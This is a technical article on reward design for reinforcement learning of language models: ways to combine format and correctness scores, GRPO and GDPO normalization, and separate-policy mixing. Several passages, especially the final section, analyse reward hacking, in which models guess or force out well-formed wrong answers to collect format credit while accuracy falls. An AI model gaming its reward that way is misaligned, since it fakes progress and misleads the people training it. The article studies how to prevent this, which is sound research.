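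The shortcut makes sense because a model that guesses between two responses is right half the time, so it can collect much of the content reward without doing the analysis. The gate gives an unexplained verdict a lower reward than any wrong verdict with an explanation. The experiment is good evidence for checking the format in this task, but it compared the gate only with having no format check, so it doesn't show that a gate works better than adding the two scores.

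The content-first gate reverses the condition, and format earns credit only if the answer is right. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, used it for a medical search agent, a model that answers a question by searching the web and reading pages, often over dozens of steps. They report that models trained on such tasks learned to force out an answer before they ran out of room for more text, even a wrong one, because a finished answer earned the format reward. Their rule removes that reward:

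R = C × (0.8 + 0.2F)

A right answer scores 0.8, or 1 if it is also well formed, and a wrong answer scores 0, so a group without a right answer provides no signal. To prepare for this, Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on search transcripts that taught it the conventions for calling tools. They also filtered the reinforcement learning data to remove questions that were too hard or too easy.

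The strictest rule multiplies the scores:

R = F × C

Multiplying the two scores gives a reward only to responses that pass both checks. The strict parser in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* in effect applied this rule. Multiplication has no weight to tune, and when both scores are binary, it is the easiest rule to explain.

When the scores are graded, multiplying them rewards format improvements more as the content improves. Suppose a program passes 40 per cent of its tests and has three of four required tags, so that the content score C is 0.4 and the format score F is 0.75. The product is 0.30, and adding the missing tag raises it by 0.10. For a program that passes every test, the same tag adds 0.25. In a sum, the tag adds the same amount in both cases. A developer may want this increasing pressure on format, but the product also rewards content improvements less when the format is poor.

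### Format as a tie-break

A lexicographic order ranks responses by content score and uses format score only to break ties. A response that passes both checks ranks first, followed by one with a right answer in the wrong format, then one with a wrong answer in the right format, and finally one that fails both.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CAS*, used a reward that produces this order for binary scores. They trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Let V be 1 if the whole response follows the required grammar, and T be 1 if the answer tags are present. Their total reward is

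R = C + 0.2 × [−C(1 − V) + (1 − C)(V + ½T(1 − V))]

A correct answer earns 1, or 0.8 if the grammar is faulty. A wrong answer earns 0.2 if the grammar is valid, 0.1 if only the answer tags are in place, and 0 otherwise. The grader reads the answer from inside its tags, so when a correct answer has faulty grammar, the error must be elsewhere in the output, perhaps in a search request.

Apart from the 0.1 for answer tags, the formula gives the same rewards as the additive reward 0.2V + 0.8C. Both deduct the same amount for a correct but malformed answer, a deduction that Zhu and colleagues describe as a guard against reward hacking. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched the reference answer on 40.1 per cent of questions, averaged over seven datasets, compared with 33.6 per cent for an earlier search agent of the same size. The reward may have contributed little to this gain, because they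 also changed how the model retrieves documents and how much it learns from low-confidence answers.

With binary scores, any additive reward with a format weight above 0 and below 0.5 ranks single responses lexicographically, by content and then by format. Graded content scores can break this order. If a program's content score is the share of 20 tests it passes, each test adds 0.05. Under R = C + 0.1F, a well-formed program that passes 18 tests scores 1.00, while a malformed one that passes 19 scores only 0.95. A format bonus of 0.04 would preserve the order. A reward model's score has no smallest step, so no fixed bonus is certain to be small enough. The developer can round such scores into bands, or sort each group lexicographically and base the reward on rank.

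Even when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, training can reduce accuracy in exchange for better format, because the algorithm raises the average reward over many responses. Under 0.2F + 0.8C, a policy that becomes 50 percentage points better at format and 10 points worse at content gains 0.10 and loses 0.08, so its average reward rises by 0.02. With a smaller format weight, it takes a larger format gain to offset the same loss of accuracy, but any positive weight allows some of these trades.

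### Setting a target for format

Developers often know how reliable the format has to be, for example because a program can tolerate one malformed output in twenty, but have no idea what weight would achieve it. A constrained formulation uses the target directly. It maximizes average content, subject to an average format score of at least τ:

maximize E[C] subject to E[F] ≥ τ

The usual method adds a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable format weight. Each rollout earns C + λF, and after each batch the training software updates the multiplier:

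λ ← max(0, λ + η(τ − pass rate))

Here η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. Suppose the target is 95 per cent, η is 0.5 and λ starts at 0. If 60 per cent of the first batch passes the format check, λ rises by 0.5 × 0.35 to 0.175. A pass rate of 80 per cent in the second batch raises it to 0.25, and 94 per cent in the third raises it to 0.255. If 99 per cent of the fourth batch passes, λ falls to 0.235. It keeps falling while the pass rate stays above 95 per cent, and can reach zero.

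With a multiplier of λ = 0.25, a gain of one percentage point in format adds as much to the objective as a gain of a quarter point in accuracy. The reward C + 0.25F is 1.25 times the weighted sum 0.8C + 0.2F, and since GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the two give the same advantages.

If the model can't reach the target pass rate, λ keeps rising. For example, if a faulty check rejects half of all good responses, the pass rate may stick at 50 per cent, and λ then rises by 0.225 per batch. After five batches, λ is above 1, and a format-only response receives a higher reward than a right answer in the wrong format. A cap on λ prevents this. λ can also oscillate, because the pass rate takes time to respond to a change in the reward. Reward curves also become harder to read, because the same response receives different rewards at different times.

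The published rewards described above all use fixed values, so they offer no evidence on whether a multiplier trains better models. A multiplier is appealing because the developer chooses a pass rate instead of guessing a weight.

### The rules compared

The table lists the reward for each of the four outcomes. The last column shows where the format-only reward falls between the lowest and highest rewards in its row, so that rules with different scales can be compared.

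| Rule | Neither | Format only | Content only | Both | Format-only position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 0.1 format and 0.9 content | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Format-first gate, Pang and colleagues | −2 | −1.5 | −2 | 2 | 12.5% |
| Format-first gate, Jiao and colleagues | −100 | −10 | −100 | 0 | 90% |
| Content-first gate, Lin and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
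| Format as tie-break, Zhu and colleagues | 0 (0.1 with answer tags) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 20% |

The additive reward, both format-first gates and the tie-break all give a wrong answer a higher reward if it is well formed. The product and the content-first gate give all wrong answers the same reward, so they provide no signal in a group with no right answer.

The product and the format-first gates give a right answer in the wrong format the same score as a wrong answer in the wrong format. The format-first gates also score it below a wrong answer in the right format, which the additive reward does only if the format weight is above 0.5.

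These differences matter only while some responses are malformed. Once every rollout in a group passes the format check, each rule assigns one reward to right answers and another to wrong ones, and GRPO computes the same advantages under every rule. The choice of rule therefore matters little for a model that already formats nearly all its responses correctly.

Before that point, a rule can reinforce wrong answers by putting them above the group's mean. Write s for the last column as a fraction. Under a format-first gate, a well-formed wrong answer is above the mean when

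malformed responses / well-formed right answers > (1 − s) / s

With the values that Pang and colleagues chose, s is 0.125 and the limit is 7, so malformed responses must outnumber well-formed right answers by more than seven to one before training encourages well-formed wrong answers. With the values that Jiao and colleagues chose, s is 0.9 and the limit is one-ninth, so a single malformed response in a group of eight is enough to encourage them, even if most of the other responses are right. Jiao and colleagues wanted the model to learn the format first, and their penalty does prioritize format, but the model gets much weaker guidance about which verdicts are right until the malformed responses disappear.

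The same formula works for the additive reward if the count of right answers includes malformed ones. At a format weight of 0.1, the limit is 9.

The rules also rank whole policies differently. In the multiplication example, policy A is right 70 per cent of the time and tags 60 per cent of its answers, while policy B is right 50 per cent of the time and tags every answer. A scores higher under the additive reward in the table (0.69 against 0.55) and under the content-first gate (0.64 against 0.50). B scores higher under the product (0.50 against 0.42) and under Pang and colleagues' gate (0.25 against −0.23). The product therefore suits output that goes to a program which discards untagged answers, and the additive reward and content-first gate suit a reader who does not need tags.

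### The claim that simple sums work best

Lu and colleagues write that "simple additive format rewards often achieve the best performance", and that more complicated conditions or text-matching rules can reduce accuracy. Their evidence does not address whether an additive reward works better than a gate, although the sentence is easy to read as advice to use the additive reward.

Their format checks add partial credit for each correct tag. They also describe an alternative check that gives 1 if a response contains a boxed answer followed by no more than 70 characters, and 0 otherwise. They report that training with this alternative collapsed early and performance fell substantially, but they give no figures for the run.

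The failure is believable because such a limit easily rejects good answers, but it is little evidence of how to combine format with content. Lu and colleagues describe their reward as made up of an accuracy reward and a format reward, and presumably used the strict check in the same way. If so, an additive reward with a bad format check failed. They don't state the weights. If the two scores counted equally, a right answer with a long ending would have received 1, the same as a wrong answer with a short one.

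The experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B compared format rewards with no format reward and did not test a gate. The claim is reasonable as advice to give partial credit in the format check and allow harmless text, but it doesn't show whether a sum, a gate or a product is the best way to use the check's result.

### Choosing a rule

The developer can also base this choice on the sample used to measure how often the starting model's outputs are well formed, if they sort the outputs into the four outcomes with a lenient parser.

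If nearly all of the model's responses are well formed, multiplying the two scores is a good default because it needs no weights and the other rules would give almost the same advantage values. It also suits a model whose output goes to software that rejects malformed output, provided that fine-tuning has already taught the model the format.

The product is a poor choice for a model whose responses are often right but rarely well formed. Suppose 40 per cent of responses are right and, independently, 10 per cent are well formed. Only 4 per cent are both, so 72 per cent of groups of eight contain no response that the product rewards. Under the content-first gate, only 2 per cent of groups lack a rewarded response. A format-first gate can be worse than the product in this case. With Pang and colleagues' values, the average reward is −1.81, so well-formed wrong answers (−1.5) score above average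 and malformed right ones (−2) score below it. An additive reward with a small format weight, or a content-first gate, makes better use of the model's existing accuracy.

A model that is rarely right presents the opposite problem. If 2 per cent of responses are right and half are well formed, 85 per cent of groups of eight give no signal under the content-first gate. An additive reward produces a signal in about 99 per cent of groups, but in most of them the signal reflects only format. GRPO scales up the small differences in those groups, so reducing the format weight does not weaken the signal. Once the model has learned the format, groups without right answers again give no signal. Format credit can't teach a model to solve problems that are beyond it, and easier questions or more worked examples are likely to help more.

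Whether to give credit for format alone also depends on how little work a format-only response takes. For a search agent, it may take one guess and a pair of tags, while a real attempt takes dozens of steps and may reach the length limit. Lin and colleagues chose the content-first gate in this setting, where credit for format alone is hard to justify. For Zhou and colleagues' programs, passing the format check meant writing code that ran. That is closer to real progress, so a small additive credit is easier to defend, although a trivial program can also run.

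A format-first gate is safer when right answers are easy to guess and the analysis matters. A model that chooses between two responses can be right half the time without any analysis, and a content-first gate with Lin and colleagues' values would give such guesses an average reward of 0.4. Another option is to make guessing harder by changing the questions, as Pang and colleagues did when they rewrote multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones.

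Before training, it helps to write the lowest-effort response that passes the format check and the lowest-effort response that is sometimes correct, and to calculate the average reward for each. If either average is nearly as high as that of a real attempt by the starting model, the weights or the rule for combining the scores need to change.

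## How reward normalization changes the weights

GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which depends on the weights and on how much each score varies. A format reward with a weight of 0.1 therefore does not make up a tenth of every update. The same format score can have a large effect on the update for one question and very little on another.

### Two groups of eight

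Suppose the reward is 0.1F + 0.9C and the model gets a hard question wrong in all eight rollouts. Four rollouts are well formed and get a reward of 0.1, and the other four get 0. The mean is 0.05 and every reward is 0.05 away from it, so the standard deviation (dividing by G) is also 0.05. The well-formed rollouts therefore get an advantage of (0.1 − 0.05) / 0.05 = +1, and the malformed ones get −1. Reducing the format weight to 0.01 divides both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages are still +1 and −1, as they are for any positive format weight.

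On an easier question, one rollout is right and well formed, three are well formed but wrong, and four fail both checks. Their rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 have a mean of 0.1625 and a standard deviation of 0.320, which gives advantages of +2.62, −0.20 and −0.51. Being well formed raises a wrong answer's advantage by 0.31 here, compared with 2 on the hard question. The format weight therefore has more than six times the effect on the hard question, where the model has no right answer to learn from.

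Per-channel normalization normalizes each score within the group before weighting and adding them:

A_i = w_F × (F_i − mean(F)) / std(F) + w_C × (C_i − mean(C)) / std(C)

On the hard question, the normalized format score is +1 for the four well-formed rollouts and −1 for the others. The content scores are all zero, so with the same weights the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. On the easier question, the normalized format scores are the same, and the normalized content score is 2.65 for the right answer and −0.38 for each wrong one. The weighted sums are +2.48 for the right answer, −0.24 for well-formed wrong answers and −0.44 for malformed ones.

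The last column of the table shows a simpler alternative, which subtracts the group's mean reward and leaves out the division.

| Question and outcome | Rollouts | Reward | Normalize the sum | Normalize each score | Subtract the mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, format only | 4 | 0.1 | +1.00 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Hard, neither | 4 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Easier, both | 1 | 1 | +2.62 | +2.48 | +0.84 |
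| Easier, format only | 3 | 0.1 | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| Easier, neither | 4 | 0 | −0.51 | −0.44 | −0.16 |

With per-channel normalization, a well-formed wrong answer gains 0.2 over a malformed one on both questions, so a group whose answers differ only in format no longer has as much influence as a group that contains a right answer.

Within a single group, ordinary GRPO stays closer to the written weights than per-channel normalization does. It divides the whole reward by one number, so a right answer is always worth nine times as much as correct format. Per-channel normalization divides the two scores by different numbers. On the easier question, correct format is worth 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and a right answer is worth 0.9 / 0.331 = 2.72, nearly 14 times as much. Only the method in the last column applies the weights exactly as written, 0.1 for correct format and 0.9 for a right answer in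 every group.

### When one score barely varies

A score that is the same for the whole group cancels under all three methods. Under ordinary GRPO, the weight on the other score then cancels too, so a weight the designer chose can have no effect. In *Mental-R1*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to assess mental health from written statements. They rewarded format with +α or −α and the answer with +η or −η, and they made η larger for rare diagnoses and small datasets. All rollouts for a question share the same η, and Wang and colleagues point out that η matters only when the format and answer scores both vary within the group.

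For example, η might be 2 for a rare diagnosis and 0.5 for a common one. Once every rollout is well formed, a group with half its answers right gets advantages of +1 and −1 for either diagnosis, so the emphasis on rare diagnoses disappears. Per-channel normalization would preserve the emphasis if the software multiplied the normalized answer score by η. The full method beat the best competing reinforcement learning method by an average of 10.4 points on eight datasets, but it also changed how the model explores during its reasoning, so we can't infer much about the weights from this result.

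Per-channel normalization causes a different problem when a score is nearly constant, because dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges rare differences. If only one rollout in a group of G fails the format check, its normalized format score is −√(G − 1), which is −2.65 in a group of eight and −7.94 in a group of 64.

Suppose half of the responses in a group of eight are right, and the only malformed response is one of the right ones. With format and content weighted at 0.5 each, ordinary GRPO gives the malformed right answer the same advantage as a well-formed wrong answer, −0.77. Per-channel normalization gives it −0.82 and the wrong answers −0.31, so training discourages it more strongly than the wrong answers. For the malformed right answer to have the higher advantage under per-channel normalization, the format weight must be below 0.40. In a group of 64 where half the responses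 are right and only one of those is malformed, the weight must be below 0.20. A weight of 0.1 meets both limits, but a model that rarely makes format errors may need a lower format weight than one that is still learning the format.

Normalization can magnify tiny differences between graded scores. If a judge model gives four responses 0.900 and the other four 0.902, the normalized scores are −1 and +1, as if half the group had passed a test and half had failed. Most software adds a small constant to the standard deviation, but a constant of 0.0001 would only reduce these scores to ±0.91. Rounding the judge's scores before normalizing them removes such differences.

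If the training software normalizes each score separately before adding them, it has to apply the weights after normalization. Many reward functions build the weights into the scores instead, returning 0.1 for correct format and 0.9 for a right answer. Normalization then cancels both weights. On the easier question above, the advantages become +3.65, +0.62 and −1.38, and training now encourages well-formed wrong answers.

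### GDPO's method

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) proposed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (*GDPO*), which uses per-channel normalization with an extra step that rescales the whole batch. They start with a group of two rollouts and two equally weighted rewards, each 0 or 1. If the rollouts earn totals of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (They divide by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by G, as above, would give −1 and +1.) GRPO gives the same advantages for totals of 0 and 2, and for totals of 1 and 2.

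Liu and colleagues call this a collapse of distinct reward combinations, and they argue that a response which earns both rewards should get a stronger push than one which earns a single reward. For rollout j of question i, GDPO calculates the advantage in three steps:

1. A_k(i, j) = (r_k(i, j) − mean of r_k in the group) / (standard deviation of r_k in the group), for each reward k

2. A_sum(i, j) = w_1 A_1(i, j) + … + w_n A_n(i, j)

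3. Â(i, j) = (A_sum(i, j) − mean of A_sum in the batch) / (standard deviation of A_sum in the batch + ε)

After two steps, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71, but 0 and 2 give −1.41 and +1.41.

Another of the paper's examples is wrong. Three rollouts each earn a total of 1, two by passing the first check and one by passing the second. Their scores are (1, 1, 0) on the first check and (0, 0, 1) on the second, so the normalized values are exact opposites and add up to zero when the weights are equal, though the paper states that GDPO gives this group non-zero advantages.

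Liu and colleagues also count the distinct advantage values that each method can produce, and find that GDPO produces many more as groups get larger. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for graded scores. If training adds the rewards first, and the other rollouts stay the same, a rollout's advantage depends only on its total. GDPO therefore retains information that GRPO discards. That information may not be useful, since two responses with the same weighted total are equally good by the designer's weights. The argument about the balance between groups supports GDPO more strongly.

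The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as a developer adds rewards. In NVIDIA's trials, some runs without it failed to converge. The step uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole batch, so it preserves the relative sizes of the groups' advantages. If a batch contained only the two questions above, the advantages would become ±0.15 on the hard question and +3.70, −0.36 and −0.66 on the easier one.

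The protection weakens when right answers are rare. In a batch of 64 questions, with 63 like the hard one and one like the easier one, rescaling raises the hard questions' advantages to ±0.65. If no rollout in the batch is right, these advantages return to ±1 and the format weight cancels again. So even under GDPO, a small format weight may barely restrain format learning at the start of training on hard questions.

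### The tool-calling trial

In NVIDIA's most direct test, Liu and colleagues used a format reward and a correctness reward to train two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. They trained on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question. The format reward was 1 if the response had all the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameters and values matched the reference calls. They ran each method five times and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard set of tool-use problems. The table shows the averages.

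| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures for both models, but the trial changed the weights as well as the normalization. In GRPO's summed reward, correctness ranged over six points and format over one. Normalizing each reward separately removes that difference in scale, so GDPO in effect gave format more weight. That may explain some of the improvement in format, but the trial did not include a run of GRPO with a higher format weight to test this.

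Dr. GRPO (a variant of GRPO) and DeepSeek's V3.2 model both leave out the division by the standard deviation because it introduces a difficulty bias. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is smallest when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard questions more influence. Subtracting only the mean avoids this bias and applies the weights exactly as written. Surprisingly, the model trained this way in NVIDIA's trial reached a correctness reward close to GDPO's but never learned the format.

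Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability, but the written weights could also explain it. Without the division, correct format adds one point while the correctness reward can vary by six, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely produced the format at the start. If 4.74 per cent of rollouts passed the format check, only about 18 per cent of groups of four would contain a well-formed one. Ordinary GRPO enlarges the format difference whenever correctness hardly varies, which may be how the model learned the format. If so, a higher format weight could have prevented the failure.

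The amplification on hard questions helps when the model has yet to learn the format, but it does harm when training uses updates on format that the model could learn later. A developer can avoid it while keeping GRPO by dropping every group without a right answer, though the model then gets no format practice on those questions.

### Changing the weight and changing the condition

The other NVIDIA experiments used a length limit instead of a format check. Like format, length is easier to check and to learn than the task itself. Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and another 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens.

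Under both methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to keep within the limit in about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell. That reward then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to decline again after about 400 steps. Training lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 in all three models, but by less with GDPO than with GRPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 29.8 per cent to 23.1 per cent with GRPO and 29.4 per cent with GDPO. The 7-billion-parameter version went from 55.4 to 50.2 and 53.1 per cent, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.7 to 54.6 and 56.9 per cent.

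The obvious remedy is to give length a smaller weight. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model with the correctness weight fixed at 1 and different length weights. Each cell gives AIME accuracy, then the percentage of responses over the length limit. "Conditioned" means that a response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
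|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Without the condition, halving the length weight barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference, and even then fewer than 5 per cent of responses were too long. This fits the arithmetic, because the length weight has no effect once every rollout in a group meets the limit. GRPO's accuracy still rose by about three points as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25.

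The condition, which applies the content-first gate to length, had a much larger effect. It stops the model from earning the length reward with short wrong answers. At full weight, it raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the 55.4 per cent that the model scored before training. The share of responses over the length limit rose to 12.3 per cent, still far below the original 85.6 per cent.

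Liu and colleagues write that changing the length weight had more predictable effects with the condition in place. This is clearest for GRPO, whose share of overlong responses rose steadily from 29.2 to 51.2 per cent as the weight fell. GDPO's share jumped to 31.9 per cent at a weight of 0.75 and barely changed as it fell further.

Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 also closed much of the gap in accuracy between the two methods. With the condition, GRPO averaged 68.3 per cent and GDPO 70.4 per cent over five maths tests at a weight of 1, and 70.6 and 71.2 per cent at 0.25. GDPO still exceeded the limit less often, in 13.8 per cent of responses against 20.2 per cent for GRPO.

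AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The researchers report repeated runs only for tool calling. A two-point gap in one column is therefore weak evidence, but the pattern across models and weights is more convincing.

They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 programming problems for 400 steps. They first used two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for length, which was given only when a program passed every test. With these, GDPO beat GRPO on all four test sets by 1.1 to 3.3 points. They then added a reward for code that runs without errors, which is close to the format score that Zhou and colleagues used for their programs. With three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses on all four sets. On the CodeContests set, for example, 2.5 per cent of GDPO's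 programs had errors, compared with 3.9 per cent of GRPO's.

### Results from other projects

Normalizing each reward separately is easiest to justify when the rewards have very different scales. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without an answer key. One reward measured how many rollouts agreed on the final answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other measured the model's confidence in its own words, on a different scale. When they added the rewards before normalizing, confidence had about ten times as much influence on the update as agreement, and accuracy fell.

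Their code also gave a reward of 0.1 for putting the answer in a box. It added that reward to the agreement reward and normalized the two together, which kept the format reward small relative to agreement. Adding a format score to a correctness score before normalizing would work the same way, but the problem with the hard question would return, since responses in a group with no right answer would differ only in format.

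Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) give a different argument for per-channel normalization in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* They trained models on tasks such as identifying flower species in photographs, and argue that a format reward that quickly reaches its maximum dominates the total reward and dilutes the accuracy reward. But when every rollout in a group earns the format reward, it dominates the total without affecting the advantages.

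The clearest negative report is *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), which describes four trials of per-channel normalization on a search agent. Verma, an engineer, had been using a single reward that combined answer quality, support from the retrieved pages, search cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. This reward gave credit for good search behaviour only when the answer was good. He then normalized the components separately, using a method he distinguishes from NVIDIA's similarly named one.

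None of the four trials beat the original reward. The first failed and the second was unstable, and neither has a measured score. The third ran out of memory at about step 213, before the model had learned anything. In the fourth, the model had also learned nothing by about step 250.

Verma blames correlation between the components. Correlation alone would not make them cancel, since two rewards that rise together push the model in the same direction. But he also writes that trajectories that search well tend to cost more, so a penalty on cost would oppose the reward for a good answer. Suppose answer quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 within a group and the cost penalty has one of 0.02. Quality then has 20 times the influence of cost in a plain sum, but only equal influence after per-channel normalization with equal weights. This would fit his diagnosis that the trials diluted the signal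 from answer quality.

These trials are weak evidence because none of the components was a format score, the runs failed in different ways, and the successful run also used a technique that limits updates to certain tokens. They do show that normalizing each reward doesn't remove the need to choose weights. A designer who switches to normalization has to choose the weights again, because the old ones may have relied on differences in scale.

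For a single format check and a right-or-wrong answer, GRPO with a small format weight is still a reasonable starting point. Per-channel normalization is worth trying if the responses in many groups differ only in format and accuracy stalls while format improves, or if the content score comes from a reward model whose scale is unrelated to the format check's.

### Training a separate policy for each reward

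All these methods combine the rewards into one advantage for one policy. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes PRISM, which trains a separate policy for each reward and combines the policies when generating text. With format and content rewards, PRISM trains one policy on each reward and a third, negative policy to produce responses that fail on either.

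The three share one language model. Each has its own prefix, a short sequence of learned numbers that the software places alongside the prompt. At each step of generation, the model calculates logits, its raw scores for every possible next token, under each prefix. The software combines them:

z = α_F z_F + α_C z_C − γ z_neg

The weights satisfy α_F + α_C − γ = 1. Subtracting the negative policy's logits makes the tokens it favours less likely. The combined policy also generates the rollouts for training, but each policy learns from its own normalized advantages. Only the format and content policies update the shared model. Training the negative policy changes only its prefix, so the shared model does not learn to produce bad responses.

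Liang and colleagues compared this method with GDPO and with GRPO on the sum or product of the rewards. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Tool-use accuracy uses the same matching rules as the training reward. ScienceQA and GPQA are sets of science questions, and "joint" is the percentage of answers that were both correct and well formed.

| Training | Tool use, correct format | Tool use, accuracy | ScienceQA, joint | GPQA, joint |
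|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.98 | 7.20 | 36.73 | 16.52 |
| GRPO, sum | 64.43 | 27.82 | 83.55 | 27.46 |
| GRPO, product | 88.22 | 33.71 | 84.02 | 24.11 |
| GDPO | 93.81 | 36.38 | 82.80 | 26.79 |
| Separate policies | 95.23 | 36.20 | 84.11 | 28.57 |

GDPO beat the sum by a wide margin on tool use, where it roughly matched separate policies, but did slightly worse than the sum on the science questions. These results are useful evidence from outside NVIDIA, but Liang and colleagues describe a version of GDPO that rescales the summed advantages within each group instead of across the batch. On the hard question with no right answers, that turns ±0.1 back into ±1 and loses the balance between groups. If their code follows their equation, NVIDIA's version might have performed differently.

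Separate policies clearly outperformed the alternatives only with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which never produced the required format before training. They reached a joint score of 68.51 per cent on ScienceQA, compared with 58.04 for GDPO, and 28.35 per cent on GPQA, compared with 9.60 for the best alternative. For the Qwen model of the same size, the paper reports an overall gain of 8.0 points, but this relies on a GPQA average that does not match the underlying scores, which give a gain of about 2.6 points.

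The separation may account for only part of the benefit. When the researchers replaced the reward-specific policies with one shared positive policy and kept the negative one, correct format in tool use fell from 95.23 to 94.03 per cent and accuracy fell from 36.20 to 34.38 per cent.

The method's main advantage is that a developer can change the weights after training. In a test with three rewards, the rate of correct format was highest when the format policy had the largest weight, and accuracy was highest when the correctness policy did. However, memory and computation grow with the number of policies, both in training and in use. These extra requirements are easier to justify when different users want different trade-offs from the same model, since a product that always needs the same format gains little from adjustable weights.

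## When the model earns format credit without solving the task

If credit for correct format is easier to earn than credit for a right answer, a policy can raise its average reward throughout a training run without solving more problems. Lin and colleagues show this happening to their medical search agent when they trained it with an additive reward. The format score rose steadily, but the correctness score moved up and down with no clear upward trend. When they trained the agent with their content-first gate instead, both scores rose.

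They write that the additive reward failed even though format made up only a small part of it. They don't give the weight or the final scores, and they report no repeated runs. Reinforcement learning with the gate also contributed a fairly small part of the agent's progress. Fine-tuning on worked searches raised the agent's score on their 140-question medical benchmark from 40.7 to 52.2 per cent, and reinforcement learning then added 3.5 points, or about five questions. The comparison is still valuable because the reward that failed was an actual format score.

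### How a shortcut takes over

Suppose a search agent guesses without searching in a tenth of its rollouts and searches before answering in the others. A guess is always well formed and is right 5 per cent of the time. When the agent searches, it produces a well-formed answer 60 per cent of the time and reaches the length limit in the remaining cases. Its answer is right in 20 per cent of all searches. If format and content are each worth one point, guessing earns 1.05 points on average and searching earns 0.80.

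A completion rate of 60 per cent is realistic for hard searches. Before reinforcement learning, the agent that Lin and colleagues trained finished 58 per cent of the questions in BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, within its limits on tool calls and text. It finished 68 per cent of the questions in the Chinese version.

The table shows what happens as guessing spreads. The last column assumes that all questions are equally hard.

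| Rollouts that guess | Correct format | Right answer | Average reward | Groups of eight with no right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 18.5% | 0.825 | 19% |
| 50% | 80% | 12.5% | 0.925 | 34% |
| 90% | 96% | 6.5% | 1.025 | 58% |
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 1.05 | 66% |

The average reward rises by 27 per cent while accuracy falls by almost three-quarters.

The shift toward guessing also accelerates as guesses become more common. Training can reinforce only the responses it samples, so guesses get few updates while they are rare and many more once they make up half the rollouts. Fewer groups then contain a right answer, and the format weight cancels out in groups without one.

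Even a small format weight can lead an agent to guess instead of search. With weights of 0.1 for format and 0.9 for content, searching earns more on average than guessing (0.24 versus 0.145). But on questions that are too hard for the agent, both get a content score near zero, and guessing earns more through its higher format score, however small the format weight. Because the same network answers every question, a habit of guessing learned on hard questions can spread to easier ones.

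### A theory of the failure

Li and colleagues analyse the problem using two rewards that are each either 0 or 1, a primary reward such as correctness and an auxiliary reward such as brevity. In their simplified model, the policy faces one prompt and chooses among three actions. Action a₀ earns nothing, a₁ is the easy behaviour that always earns the auxiliary reward, and a₂ is an attempt at the task.

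| Action | Both rewards | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a₁ | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The compatibility of the two rewards, η, is the chance that a response earns both. The primary success rate, ρ, is the chance that an attempt at the task succeeds when it does not earn both rewards.

A function f(primary, auxiliary) combines the rewards. It is symmetric if it gives the same credit for either reward alone, so that f(1,0) = f(0,1), as an equally weighted sum does. The difference in expected reward between the easy behaviour and the attempt is then

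E[f | a₁] − E[f | a₂] = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

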